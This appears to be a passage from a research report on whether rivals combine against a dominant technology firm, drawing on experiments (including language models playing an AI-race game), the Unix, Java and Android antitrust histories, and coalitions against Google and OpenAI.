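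The game's setup limits what it can show about rival labs. With only two companies, there can't be two followers to combine against a leader. Having one American and one Chinese company also almost guarantees blocs along national lines. The game is better evidence that companies turn to governments when a race gets tense than that they turn to each other.

### Racing when behind

A company that falls behind can also respond alone, by taking more risks. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied this in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, pairing online volunteers who each played a company. In each round, both players simultaneously chose between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average.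 The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split them.

Players also earned a few points each round. Two safe players got 1 point each, and two unsafe players got 2 each. If they chose differently, the unsafe player got 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. Only a winner could lose all the points from the race at the end. The chance of this was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for a winner who had played unsafe in every round, and half that for a winner who had played unsafe in half of them.

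A nine-round race shows why caution is hard to keep up. If both players are always safe, they tie and get 59 points each. If one of them chooses unsafe just once, that player wins the whole prize. Even with the 90% maximum risk, one unsafe round adds only a 10% chance of losing everything, so that player can expect about 99 points, or about 103 with the 60% maximum. But if both players are unsafe in every round, each can expect only about 7 points with the 90% maximum and 27 with the 60% maximum. With the 10% maximum, each can expect 61, slightly more than if both had always been safe.

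Of 471 people recruited, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people. From the second round on, players chose unsafe development 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that people's attitude to risk would affect how often they chose unsafe development. The results supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10% group later.

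The opponent's previous move mattered most. In one model, an unsafe move by the opponent more than doubled the odds of an unsafe move in the next round. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. After both players had chosen safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this result was barely statistically significant, and it lost significance when the model left out the player's first move. Among players who had just chosen unsafe, the estimates instead suggest that those ahead were slightly more likely to do so again. A simpler model that ignored these differences showed no clear tendency for players who were behind to take more risks. All of these results came from exploratory analysis after the original predictions had failed.

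The experiment is fairly good evidence that recklessness spreads from one competitor to the other, but only weak evidence that being behind causes recklessness.

### The same race with language models

For *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the race. Fernández Domingos and Han co-wrote the paper, so this was not an independent check. The researchers compared 60 records of play from each of seven models with 340 from the human players. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%.

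Play varied widely among people but little among copies of most models. GPT-5.4-nano chose unsafe 54% of the time, close to the human average, but it didn't play like a human. The opponent's previous move best predicted the human players' choices but had little effect on the model's.

The researchers also ran 180 races with three to five players, using only the two OpenAI models. Adding competitors had no consistent effect. GPT-5-nano's unsafe share rose from 16% with three players to 27% with four, then fell to 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano's stayed between 83% and 87%. With no personality in its instructions, GPT-5-nano took more risks in last place (33%) than in the lead (20%). When the instructions described its executive as fond of risk, it took more risks in the lead (63%) than in last place (50%). One likely reason is that players who take risks move faster and so end up in front.

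That sensitivity to instructions is the main problem with treating the models as stand-ins for companies. Describing the executive as very risk-loving instead of very cautious raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. It's also unclear how well the models understand the game. In a separate test, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 22% of those about how a move changed the state of the race and 17% of those about expected winnings. The seven models in the main comparison may understand more, but the researchers did not give them the same full test.

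Both race experiments measure risk-taking under competitive pressure. They don't test alliance formation, because the players couldn't talk, pool their progress, agree on a split or act jointly against whoever was ahead, and with two players there is nobody to ally with. The results are still relevant because a follower that gambles on catching up alone may see less need for allies.

### From players to companies

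Of all these designs, the board game is closest to the question of who allies with whom, but it probably makes allying look easier than it is. An alliance took a moment to form, cost nothing, was sure to win and ended with the game. The weaker players also earned nothing from the strongest, whereas Google and SpaceX sell to Anthropic, and their shareholders could reasonably ask why they would put those sales at risk. An investor who owns shares in both the leader and a follower may not want the two companies to fight at all.

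Contracts are easier to imitate in a laboratory. Shelly fixed the division of the prize in advance, much as a contract would, and the weaker pair still formed more often than any other under both rules. But the experimenter enforced the split, so the experiment could not test whether allies would have kept to it on their own.

The laboratory experiments did not include antitrust law, so allies were free to divide the winnings. Intelligence Rising comes a little closer to modelling legal constraints, since its facilitators sometimes used a contest of dice and influence to represent a company's legal challenge to nationalisation. We can learn little from this about how a real court would treat a joint venture between labs, or how many such ventures company lawyers stop before they become public.

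Chertkoff's result is probably the most useful for companies, because it suggests that the choice of partner depends on what happens after the alliance forms. A joint letter to a government works somewhat like the board game, because signatures add up and even a weak company's name is worth having. An alliance to sell a product still has to win over customers after it forms, so the leader may be the better partner.

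## How did rivals combine against earlier dominant technology firms?

On 7 January 1988, people from about a dozen companies met at the Palo Alto offices of Digital Equipment Corporation, then one of the largest American computer makers. They were worried about the telephone company AT&T, which owned the Unix operating system. Many of the companies sold their own versions of Unix, and by May some of them had founded an organisation to build one that would eventually need no licence from AT&T.

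### AT&T, Sun and the Open Software Foundation

AT&T's Bell Laboratories began work on Unix in 1969. A 1956 settlement with the US government kept AT&T out of the computer business, so other companies licensed Unix and adapted it, as Salus (2015), in *Dueling UNIXes and the UNIX Wars*, recounts. The restriction ended when AT&T broke up in 1984. By the end of 1987 there were 600,000 Unix installations worldwide, and customers had added 256,000 of them that year, according to Saloner (1988), in *Economic Issues in Computer Interface Standardization*. (Saloner, an economist at MIT, acknowledges funding from the Open Software Foundation, the organisation that AT&T's opponents founded.)

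In late 1987 and early 1988, AT&T bought a stake in Sun Microsystems, a fast-growing workstation maker, and the two agreed to merge AT&T's version of Unix with parts of the Berkeley version that Sun used. The deal alarmed competitors, who feared that Sun would always get new software before they did. AT&T had owned Unix for almost two decades without provoking an alliance, so the timing fits Walt's theory, in which alliances form in response to threatening conduct, better than Waltz's, in which power is enough to provoke them.

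The companies first tried to bargain with AT&T. They sent its chief executive a telegram on 15 January and met one of its senior vice presidents on 28 January, but reached no agreement. In March they invited IBM to join them. On 17 May, IBM, DEC, Hewlett-Packard, Apollo, Siemens, Nixdorf and Groupe Bull announced the Open Software Foundation (OSF), which would start from IBM's version of Unix. Hitachi and Philips soon joined. Each of the nine sponsors promised $4.5 million a year for three years, or $121.5 million in total, and sponsors held three-quarters of the board seats. Ordinary members paid $25,000 a year. According to Salus, the foundation ended up with about 200 members. Even if all of them had paid the full fee, they would have contributed $5 million a year, compared with $40.5 million from the sponsors.

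AT&T and the foundation discussed combining their efforts. Then, on 18 October, ten companies including Sun, Fujitsu, Olivetti and Unisys announced an alliance that became Unix International, formed around AT&T. Three of the ten (Gould, NCR and Unisys) joined even though they had attended the January meeting at DEC and had objected to AT&T's deal with Sun.

The Open Software Foundation (OSF) meets the test for balancing only if strength is measured by control of Unix. AT&T, which owned Unix, was a minor computer maker, and IBM, the foundation's most important member, was far larger in computers. The OSF was therefore more a case of hardware companies combining against the owner of an operating system they all needed than of weak firms combining against a strong one.

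IBM and DEC also had a reason to dislike any common Unix. Saloner explains that customers who had written software for one maker's machines found it expensive to switch, so the maker could overcharge them for upgrades. Suppose a system costs $100,000 to supply and a later upgrade costs $20,000, but a locked-in customer will pay $50,000 for the upgrade. Makers who compete hard for the first sale will sell the system for $70,000, because the winner makes $30,000 on the upgrade. If every maker's machines run the same software, the customer can buy the upgrade elsewhere, and the maker loses that profit. Companies with many existing customers had the most to lose. Sun's chief executive, Scott McNealy, joked that OSF stood for "Oppose Sun Forever", and some people at Sun suspected that IBM and DEC had joined OSF to slow Unix down.

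### A model of who joined which side

Robert Axelrod, Will Mitchell and colleagues tried to explain the two camps in *Coalition Formation in Standard-Setting Alliances* (1995). They assumed that a firm wants its alliance to be large, because a widely backed standard is more likely to win, but dislikes sharing an alliance with rivals, and with close rivals most of all. The value to firm i of belonging to alliance A is

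Uᵢ(A) = S(A) − α D(A) − (α + β) C(A).

S(A) is the combined size of all members of alliance A, D(A) is the combined size of the members that are distant rivals of firm i, and C(A) is the combined size of those that are close rivals. The number α measures how much a firm dislikes allying with any rival, and β measures how much more it dislikes allying with a close one.

The analysis covers nine computer firms. Apollo, Intergraph, Silicon Graphics and Sun were specialists in technical workstations, while AT&T, DEC, Hewlett-Packard, IBM and Prime were generalists that sold a broader range of computers. Firms of the same type were close rivals, while specialists and generalists were distant rivals. A division into alliances is stable (a Nash equilibrium) if no single firm would gain by switching sides.

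There are 256 ways to sort nine firms into two camps, counting the one that puts them all together. With α and β both set to 1, the benefit of a distant rival's size exactly cancels the dislike of it. Each firm then simply picks the side with less weight in close rivals, so the specialists split among themselves and the generalists do the same. That leaves two stable divisions, which differ only in which half of the specialists goes with which half of the generalists:

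- AT&T, Sun, IBM and Prime against Apollo, DEC, Hewlett-Packard, Intergraph and Silicon Graphics.
- AT&T, IBM, Prime, Apollo, Intergraph and Silicon Graphics against Sun, DEC and Hewlett-Packard.

The model's first prediction is close to what happened. It is wrong only about IBM, which helped found the OSF instead of joining AT&T. IBM may have done so because the foundation chose IBM's software as its starting point, a kind of inducement the model doesn't include.

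AT&T and Sun were already partners, which rules out the second division. If the other seven firms had chosen sides by tossing a coin, they would have come within one firm of the prediction about 6% of the time (8 of 128 combinations). The match is decent evidence from a single case, though the researchers knew the outcome when they chose how to measure size and rivalry.

The model also doesn't include a leading firm. It predicts the membership of the two camps roughly correctly from size and rivalry alone, so firms that were mostly avoiding their closest competitors can look, from a list of members, like a coalition against a leader. The Sun deal can explain why the camps formed in 1988, which the model can't.

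The model also assumes that each firm joins only one side. *Why are some coalitions more successful than others in setting standards?* (M'Chirgui, Chanel and Calcei, 2010) examines a later contest, between the Blu-ray and HD-DVD video discs, in which some companies belonged to both coalitions. Companies that can hedge by joining both sides are weaker allies than the model assumes.

### The truce of 1993

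By the end of 1989 the OSF had produced Motif, a well-received user interface, and had chosen the core of its operating system. Then the economy worsened. Bull, DEC, IBM and Siemens's computer business all lost money in 1991 and 1992, and AT&T sold its share of Sun, ending the partnership that had started the quarrel.

By March 1993, Microsoft was about to release Windows NT, an operating system for the workstations and corporate servers on which Unix makers depended. On 17 March, six companies from both Unix camps (Hewlett-Packard, IBM, SCO, Sun, Univel and USL) announced a Common Open Software Environment, or COSE. DEC, which supported NT, was not among them. The companies' press release, *Unix Leaders Announce Common Open Software Environment* (1993), gave customer demand as the reason. In Tech Monitor's *IBM-Hewlett alliance aims for Unified Unix*, a Hewlett-Packard manager said that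 large customers had pressed for a standard but that the threat of NT had inspired the effort.

COSE covered the desktop and programming interfaces but left each company its own kernel, the core of the operating system, so members could share a standard and still compete. Microsoft's product manager for NT dismissed COSE as hype but admitted that a common kernel would have been a much stronger move. More than 75 companies later endorsed a common programming interface, according to Tech Monitor's *Over 75 companies come together to give Unified Unix their blessing*. The first compliant systems were not expected until at least the middle of the following year, and by then Microsoft expected to be on its second version of NT.

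Unix International disbanded in 1993, after AT&T sold its Unix business to the software company Novell, and the Open Software Foundation merged into a standards body in 1996. Salus thinks the winner was Linux, a free system that none of these companies had started. A lawsuit by AT&T's Unix subsidiary had delayed Linux's main free competitor, the Berkeley version of Unix, by almost two years.

West and Dedrick (2001), in *Open Source Standardization*, argue that a company sponsoring its own standard has to give up some control to get others to adopt it. Microsoft and Intel each kept control of one layer of the PC and encouraged competition in the rest. Linux's developers gave up almost all control, so hardware companies could adopt it without fearing that a competitor would steer it, an advantage neither consortium could match. Everyone had feared this of AT&T, and many had feared it of IBM.

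### The alliance around Java and the browser

In the mid-1990s Windows ran on about 90% of personal computers. Most software worked only on Windows, so customers bought Windows and programmers kept writing for it. Sun's Java language let programmers write an application once and run it on any computer with the right supporting software. According to the D.C. Circuit's appeals ruling in *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation* (2001), the browser company Netscape agreed in May 1995 to distribute that software with every copy of its browser. If enough programs came to rely on the browser and Java, the choice of operating system would matter much less.

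IBM and Oracle backed Java because they sold servers and databases and gained little from Windows. In 1996 they joined Sun, Netscape and Apple in publishing a specification for a "network computer", a cheap machine that would run programs from the internet. Bill Gates, Microsoft's chief executive, had already described a device "far less expensive than a PC" as a "scary possibility" in *The Internet Tidal Wave*, a May 1995 memo that also put Netscape's share of browser use at 70% (quoted in The Ringer, 2018). The network computer sold badly once ordinary PCs became cheap.

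This alliance meets the criteria for balancing more easily than the OSF does. The firms acted together, after Microsoft had become dominant, to reduce the dependence on Windows that kept customers with Microsoft. The alliance also fits the idea that firms with complementary products make better allies than close competitors, since one had a programming language, another had a browser, and the others had business customers.

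Microsoft fought back partly by pressuring individual members of the alliance. Intel was developing a fast version of Java for Windows. In August 1995, Gates told Intel that its cooperation with Sun and Netscape was threatening its relationship with Microsoft. Intel carried on for two years. Then AMD, a competing chip company, asked Microsoft to support its graphics technology, and Gates wrote to a colleague that Microsoft could drop AMD's request if Intel backed off from Java. Intel gave in. It was one of the industry's most powerful companies, but it needed Windows, and Microsoft could turn to another chip maker.

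Microsoft also let Java programmers believe that programs built with its development tools would run on other systems, when they ran only on Windows. In one internal document, Microsoft gave its goal as "Kill cross-platform Java". It gave its browser away, while Netscape charged companies for its own. By the time the government sued, Netscape was months from its sale to AOL.

### What rivals added to the case against Microsoft

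Netscape's lawyers sent the Justice Department a confidential, book-length white paper in August 1996. Accounts of its importance differ. Andrew Gavil, a law professor, told The Ringer that it was a critical event in the development of the case, and Harry First, an antitrust official in New York, said it made Netscape's complaint credible. Daniel Rubinfeld, the Justice Department's chief antitrust economist, read it carefully but called its influence "very modest" and said many of its claims never became part of the case. Rubinfeld's account deserves more weight because he was one of three political appointees who took part in the decision to sue, though officials also have reason to play down help from a company with an interest in the outcome.

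Open lobbying began later, on 20 April 1998, a month before the lawsuit, when companies and trade associations launched the Project to Promote Competition and Innovation in the Digital Age, or ProComp. Netscape, Sun, Oracle and the database company Sybase took part, according to the Dutch magazine Computable. The Computer & Communications Industry Association announced that day that it had joined too (CCIA, 1998). The group hired Bob Dole, a former Republican presidential candidate, and Netscape retained Robert Bork, a former judge. Both were better known for criticising antitrust regulation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft Foes Join Forces to Push for Antitrust Case* (1998). Microsoft called the group unrepresentative of the industry and hired well-connected lobbyists of its own.

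The Justice Department had sued Microsoft before ProComp formed, first in 1994 and again in 1997 for allegedly breaking the resulting settlement, so the group can't have started the government's interest in the company. At most, it made a broader case politically easier to bring.

The US Justice Department and 20 state attorneys general sued Microsoft on 18 May 1998. Competitors supplied witnesses and background, but most of the damaging evidence came from Microsoft's own emails. In 2000 the trial judge found the company liable on three of four claims and ordered it split into two companies.

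A year later, the appeals court upheld part of the central finding, that Microsoft had unlawfully protected its operating-system monopoly. Microsoft had deceived programmers, threatened Intel and used contracts to push software companies towards its version of Java. The court reversed the finding that Microsoft had tried to monopolise browsers and sent back the claim that it had illegally tied its browser to Windows. It also overturned the break-up order, partly because the trial judge had refused to hold a hearing on the remedy, and sent the case to a different judge because the first had given secret interviews to reporters.

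Some of the Microsoft conduct that Sun disliked most was lawful. Microsoft's version of Java was incompatible with Sun's but faster, and the court held that a monopolist may build an incompatible product.

The trial judge found too little evidence that Sun's and Netscape's software would already have created real competition for Windows without Microsoft's interference. The appeals court said the government didn't have to prove this, only that the software was a plausible emerging threat and that crushing such threats could help a monopoly survive. The judges called this test "rather edentulous" (toothless), and they wanted stronger proof before any court broke up a company.

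The Justice Department stopped seeking a break-up of Microsoft and settled. The settlement, which took effect in 2002, required Microsoft to disclose technical information to competitors and let PC makers promote other companies' software. A three-person technical committee monitored compliance. Most of the terms lasted until 2011.

Microsoft then paid to settle with its opponents one at a time. The coalition lasted about as long as its members thought they might get more from the courts than from Microsoft. In 2003 Microsoft paid $750 million to AOL, which by then owned Netscape, and the following year it paid Sun almost $2 billion and Novell $536 million. The CCIA also settled in 2004, dropped its complaints and accepted Microsoft as a member.

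Netscape gained nothing in the market from the case, and people still dispute whether it weakened Microsoft. Gary Reback, Netscape's lawyer, says Google exists only because Microsoft was afraid to block it. Gavil thinks Microsoft fell behind because it had misjudged the internet, and that the lawsuit had little to do with it. Stephen Houck, who questioned Gates for the states, takes a middle view that seems the most plausible. He thinks the settlement made Microsoft careful about using Windows against new competitors, and that Google probably benefited.

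### Google, as organiser and as target

Google entered the mobile phone market as a follower. In 2007 Nokia's Symbian software ran most smartphones, Microsoft and BlackBerry had their own systems, and Apple had just released the iPhone. That November, 34 companies led by Google formed the Open Handset Alliance, whose members included Samsung, HTC, Motorola, Qualcomm and T-Mobile. They backed Android, a free operating system based on Linux. Phone makers got software they would otherwise have had to buy or write. Google could pay for most of the work because smartphones led more people to search the web and see its advertisements.

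Within a few years Android ran most of the world's smartphones, and the European Commission used the terms that had held the alliance together as evidence against Google. In 2018 it found that Google had required phone makers to install its search app and Chrome browser if they wanted certain other Google apps, and that its "anti-fragmentation" agreements had held back alternative versions of Android. Alliance members could see those agreements as a way to keep Android from splitting into incompatible versions, as Unix had.

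The FairSearch coalition helped to bring the European Commission's Android case against Google. Expedia, Kayak and other travel companies founded the coalition in 2010 to oppose Google's purchase of ITA Software, which supplied flight data. Microsoft joined the same year, and Oracle and Nokia followed. American regulators allowed the purchase with conditions. In 2013 FairSearch complained to the Commission about Android, and it later supported the Commission in court. Other companies also complained, and the decision rested on Google's contracts with phone makers, so FairSearch probably did more to draw the Commission's attention to Android than to shape the decision.

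A coalition of rivals had less to do with the European Commission's earlier case against Google over shopping searches, which began with complaints from individual companies such as Foundem, a small British price-comparison site, and Ciao, which Microsoft owned. The Commission has fined Google in four antitrust cases.

| Case | Google's alleged conduct | Fine | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping, 2017 | Favoured its own price-comparison service in search results | €2.42bn | Upheld by the EU's top court in September 2024 |
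| Android, 2018 | Tied its apps together and restricted other versions of Android | €4.34bn, later cut to €4.125bn | Upheld by the top court in July 2026 |
| AdSense, 2019 | Restricted competing search advertisements on other websites | €1.49bn | Annulled by the General Court in September 2024 |
| Advertising technology, 2025 | Favoured its own advertising exchange | €2.95bn | Google said it would appeal |

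The Android judgment ended Google's challenge more than thirteen years after FairSearch complained. According to Xinhua's *EU top court upholds 4.1-bln-euro antitrust fine against Google* (2026), the General Court had cut the fine in 2022 because it rejected the part of the decision on revenue-sharing agreements. The top court accepted the reduced fine and the main findings. The fine is still the EU's largest antitrust fine, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU top court upholds record 4.1 billion euro Google fine*.

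The remedies have had less effect than the fines suggest. Google began charging European phone makers for apps it had given them free and let Android users choose from a menu of search engines, but it still handles about nine in ten European searches. Harmed companies can sue for damages, and in November 2025 a Berlin court ordered Google to pay the price-comparison site Idealo about €465 million.

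Microsoft, FairSearch's most powerful member, left the group long before the judgment, and in 2016 it and Google agreed to withdraw their regulatory complaints against each other. The CCIA, a founding member of the campaign against Microsoft, went further and supported Google in the Android case.

### Other alliances, including some that failed

| Alliance | Trigger | Main members | Instrument | Result |
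|---|---|---|---|---|
| EISA, 1988 | IBM replaced the PC's open expansion slot with one that others had to license | Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, Epson, NEC, Olivetti and four others | Shared hardware standard | IBM's design failed to become the standard; EISA sold mainly in servers, and Intel's PCI later replaced both |
| Advanced Computing Environment, 1991 | Intel's hold on PC processors and Sun's strength in workstations | Compaq, Microsoft, DEC, the chip designer MIPS | Common computer design | Fell apart in about a year, after Compaq left |
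| Symbian, 1998 | Microsoft's plans for mobile software | Nokia, Ericsson, Motorola, Psion | Jointly owned software company | Led in smartphones for years, then lost to Apple and Android |
| OpenSocial, 2007 | Facebook opened its site to outside developers | Google, MySpace, LinkedIn, Bebo | Common interface for social applications | Facebook kept growing and the standard faded |
| UALink, 2024 | Nvidia's private technology for linking AI chips | AMD, Intel, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Broadcom | Shared hardware standard | First specification in April 2025; Nvidia then opened its own link to some other companies' chips |

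Rivals usually formed these alliances in response to a new restriction or product, and seldom because of the leader's size alone. IBM had led in PCs for years, but Compaq and the others organised only after IBM tried to take back control of the PC's design.

EISA did well because its members mainly wanted to block IBM's new slot. PC makers could do that by not buying it, and customers could keep their old expansion cards. OpenSocial had the harder task of making MySpace and a dozen smaller sites as attractive as Facebook. A common interface saved programmers some work but didn't bring users' friends to those sites.

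The gains often went to a company or project outside the alliance. Intel's design replaced EISA, Linux took over much of the Unix business, and Google grew in a market that Microsoft's opponents had helped to open. Rivals that consider only how an alliance will weaken the leader may overlook who is best placed to replace that leader.

### When nobody organises

Any list of famous cases will make alliances look more common and more effective than they are, because lawsuits and standards wars produce documents and a decision not to form an alliance usually leaves no record. To estimate how often dominance provokes a coalition, a researcher would have to start with a list of dominant firms and check whether rivals combined against each one.

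Some dominant firms probably faced little combined opposition from rivals. Adobe has led in professional image editing since the 1990s without facing a well-known coalition of competitors. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Its customers Intel, TSMC and Samsung depended on it completely, and in 2012 they chose to bandwagon, or side with the dominant firm, by buying a combined 23% of its shares and helping to pay for its research.

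Even the campaign against Microsoft was narrower than it seems. *Fear and Trembling in Silicon Valley* (Heilemann, 2000) describes how Joel Klein, the government's top antitrust official, pleaded with technology executives to speak in favour of a serious remedy, but almost none would. Klein spent months trying to persuade Ted Waitt of the PC maker Gateway to testify. Waitt refused, even though he told an intermediary that Gates already hated him. Gateway depended on Microsoft to supply each new version of Windows as early as its competitors got it, Novell depended on it for technical information, and Apple depended on it for a version of Office that ran on Apple computers.

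The companies with some of the best evidence against Microsoft were often those that had the most to lose by giving it. Oracle and Sun could speak freely because they relied on Windows much less. A handful of prominent critics met secretly in December 1999 and agreed to campaign for Microsoft's breakup, but they had taken no concrete steps by the time Heilemann wrote.

Critics who wanted to weaken Microsoft could also be unsure which remedy they wanted. Scott McNealy of Sun supported a break-up, then opposed it, then supported it again. A lawyer close to Sun explained this by saying that Sun was second to Microsoft in operating systems, but would be fourth if the government split Microsoft into three operating-system companies. A rival may therefore stay silent about a leader because it is content, because it is afraid, or because it prefers one known opponent to several new ones, and public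 records seldom show which.

### What carries over to AI

Dependence on a platform is the part of this history that applies most directly to AI. A company that builds its product on a closed model is in much the same position as Gateway. Such customers may have the strongest complaints about a leading lab but be the least willing to put their names to them, so a coalition is more likely to include firms that don't need the leader's model.

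AI labs also depend on their suppliers more than Microsoft did, and some of Anthropic's suppliers are competitors. The Intel episode suggests that leverage in such a relationship depends on which side can more easily replace the other. Microsoft could threaten to help AMD. A lab can make a similar threat if it runs its models on several suppliers' chips, but not if it is tied to a single cloud.

IBM could support Linux because it made money on hardware and services, and Google could give Android away because it made money on search. Nvidia and the cloud companies likewise have reason to support open models because they sell complements to them. As with Linux, anyone can modify an open model, which also reassures companies that don't want a competitor to control it. However, its developer can still stop releasing new versions.

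Lock-in is weaker in AI. To leave Windows, a business had to replace its programs and retrain its staff. Developers can switch many applications to another AI model with modest rewriting and testing, and a customer who pays by the token has no expensive machine to abandon. One person's use of Claude also does little to make it more useful to someone else, so AI has nothing like the cycle that kept both customers and programmers on Windows. Lock-in may grow, however, because an AI agent connected to a company's files, permissions and internal software is much harder to replace than a chatbot.

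Easy switching between AI models both helps and hurts an alliance. A good open model can take customers from the leader within weeks, which the Open Software Foundation could never have done. But customers who can leave the leader on their own have less need of an alliance, and they can leave the alliance's product just as quickly.

The biggest difference between AI and these earlier markets is how quickly the leader changes. Windows dominated for well over a decade, so even a slow coalition could expect to face the same opponent at the end. The appeals judges in the Microsoft case still worried about the delay and wrote that "six years seems like an eternity in the computer industry". Anthropic's lead in revenue, by contrast, is only months old. A legal complaint against today's leading lab could easily produce a judgment against a company that is no longer ahead, and even a shared standard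 that takes eighteen months to write may arrive too late. Open letters and ready-made open models suit this market better because companies can organise them in weeks.

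## Did rivals combine against Google and OpenAI before 2026?

Competitors organised against both Google and OpenAI before 2026 but did little damage to either. Google led AI research for most of the 2010s, measured by published papers and computing power. OpenAI took the lead in consumer use after releasing ChatGPT in November 2022. Among companies that mainly build models, it also led in revenue and valuation until 2026.

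### OpenAI as a counterweight to Google

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that probably nobody could stop AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Altman suggested a nonprofit that would hold the technology for the world. Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI made the email public, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes it.

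Google had bought the London lab DeepMind in 2014, and the founders worried about DeepMind most. In February 2016 Musk wrote that it was causing "extreme mental stress" and had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". The next year, co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever told Musk they shared the fear that DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, could create an "AGI dictatorship". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people at most kinds of work.)

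These messages are good evidence that fear of Google was a main motive, though they may exaggerate it, because Altman was trying to recruit Musk, who already feared DeepMind, and because the two sides in a lawsuit chose which messages to release. Nando de Freitas, who reported to Hassabis at the time, called most of what the emails say about DeepMind "absolute rubbish", according to The Decoder (2024). His comment is a reason to doubt that the fear was justified, but not that the founders felt it.

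The alliance consisted mostly of individuals. Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in commitments, because $100 million would sound "hopeless" next to what Google or Facebook spent, and he offered to cover whatever others didn't. According to OpenAI's account in Fortune (2024), Musk gave the nonprofit under $45 million and other donors gave over $90 million. The total, about $135 million, was roughly half of what DeepMind spent in 2016 alone, by one estimate in the emails. Microsoft was the main company to help. In September 2016, it offered $60 million of computing for $10 million if OpenAI promoted its cloud products. Musk said the terms made him feel nauseous, and Microsoft dropped the promotion requirement within days.

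Google lost some researchers to OpenAI and probably paid others more. Altman heard on launch day that DeepMind was preparing large counteroffers, and the next day OpenAI raised its founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000. It had already hired Sutskever from Google. It also hired Ian Goodfellow, one of Google's best-known researchers, but he was back at Google by January 2018.

Google's lead did not shrink. In mid-2017 Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, another of Google's research groups, had about 100,000 GPUs (the processors used to train models), while OpenAI had 600. Google submitted 83 papers to a leading conference in early 2018, while the institutions with the next-highest totals submitted 20 to 30 each. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Tesla, warned Musk that OpenAI might be helping Google "for free" by publishing its research, since Google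 could copy any advance and apply it at a larger scale. OpenAI also bought computing from Google, and in December 2018 Altman was still arranging to move that work to Microsoft.

By then the founders had fallen out. When they discussed creating a for-profit company in 2017, Musk wanted a majority of the shares and control at the start. Brockman and Sutskever replied that this could make Musk the dictator they hoped to prevent. The founders were fighting over the prize while still far behind, not after winning it as allies do in the contest models. Musk left the board in February 2018, and that December he put OpenAI's chance of staying relevant next to Google at 0%.

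By the time OpenAI took the lead in chatbots, its 2015 coalition had broken up and Microsoft was financing it. OpenAI's founding only loosely fits the test for balancing, because its backers created a new competitor instead of combining existing ones. Google may have been better at building coalitions. In 2016, Google, Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft and IBM launched an industry group called the Partnership on AI. Brockman told Musk that Hassabis had created it to "steal OpenAI's thunder".

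### IBM, Meta and the AI Alliance

IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance on 5 December 2023, a year after ChatGPT appeared, with more than 50 companies, universities and public agencies. Members included AMD, Intel, Oracle, Dell, Sony, Stability AI, NASA and the physics laboratory CERN. Weiss (2023), in *IBM, Meta, and more than 50 others launch alliance*, described it as an apparent attempt to challenge OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Darío Gil, the head of IBM's research lab, complained that debate about AI had centred on "a very small number of institutions". When asked which ones, he replied, "You know who." None of the four companies Weiss named took part, and neither did Anthropic or Nvidia, as Maginative's *IBM and Meta Form The AI Alliance* noted.

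Members of the AI Alliance were worried about different leaders. At its launch, the alliance planned to work on open models, safety tests, training and advice to policymakers, as well as software to make a wider range of AI chips easier to use. That software would help founding members AMD, Intel and Cerebras against Nvidia more than it would hurt OpenAI.

The group had grown to more than 200 member organisations in 29 countries by April 2026, when the AI Alliance (2026) announced Project Tapestry, a platform for training a shared open model at many sites that each keep their own data. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, became its scientific adviser. The first result came on 1 September 2026. According to the AI Alliance's *Frontier · Sovereign AI*, four sites in three countries trained models together by exchanging only weights. The AI Alliance has also published benchmarks,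 guides to building AI agents and a reference design for Indian AI systems. This engineering is useful, but it gives ChatGPT customers little reason to switch.

The AI Alliance has a small budget for a group that wants to build frontier models. It is trying to raise more than $100 million in 2026, along with 10,000 GPU-years of donated computing (a GPU-year is one GPU running for a year). In 2025, Anthropic promised Microsoft 300 times that much money for computing in a single contract. The alliance now has a lobbying arm, which says "the other side is well-organized and well-funded" and warns that regulation could block open models.

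The AI Alliance was joint action and followed OpenAI's rise, but it doesn't meet the test because it is hard to name a customer, sale or legal right that it took from OpenAI. It attracted many members but little money, which fits Olson and Zeckhauser's work on free-riding.

Some shared standards had the leaders' support from the start. In December 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and the payments company Block co-founded the Agentic AI Foundation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Linux Foundation announces Agentic AI Foundation joined by Anthropic, OpenAI, Block* (2025). Anthropic contributed its Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to tools, which OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had already adopted. Anthropic was OpenAI's strongest business competitor, but OpenAI wanted to use its standard, so neither had reason to organise a bloc against the other.

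### Llama

Meta by itself put more pressure on OpenAI than the AI Alliance did. In July 2023 it released Llama 2, which almost any company could use commercially for free. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users, which included some of Meta's largest competitors, had to ask its permission. Microsoft, by then OpenAI's biggest backer, helped launch Llama 2 and offered it on its Azure cloud.

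A year later Meta released a much larger model, Llama 3.1, which performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o in Meta's own tests. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the company could give models away because it didn't make its money by selling access to them. He also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's AI, having seen Apple restrict what Meta could build for the iPhone. Advocates of open models argued more broadly that openness promotes innovation and makes the technology more transparent, according to *Meta and IBM's new AI Alliance wants to redefine the 'open' debate* (Lazzaro, 2023).

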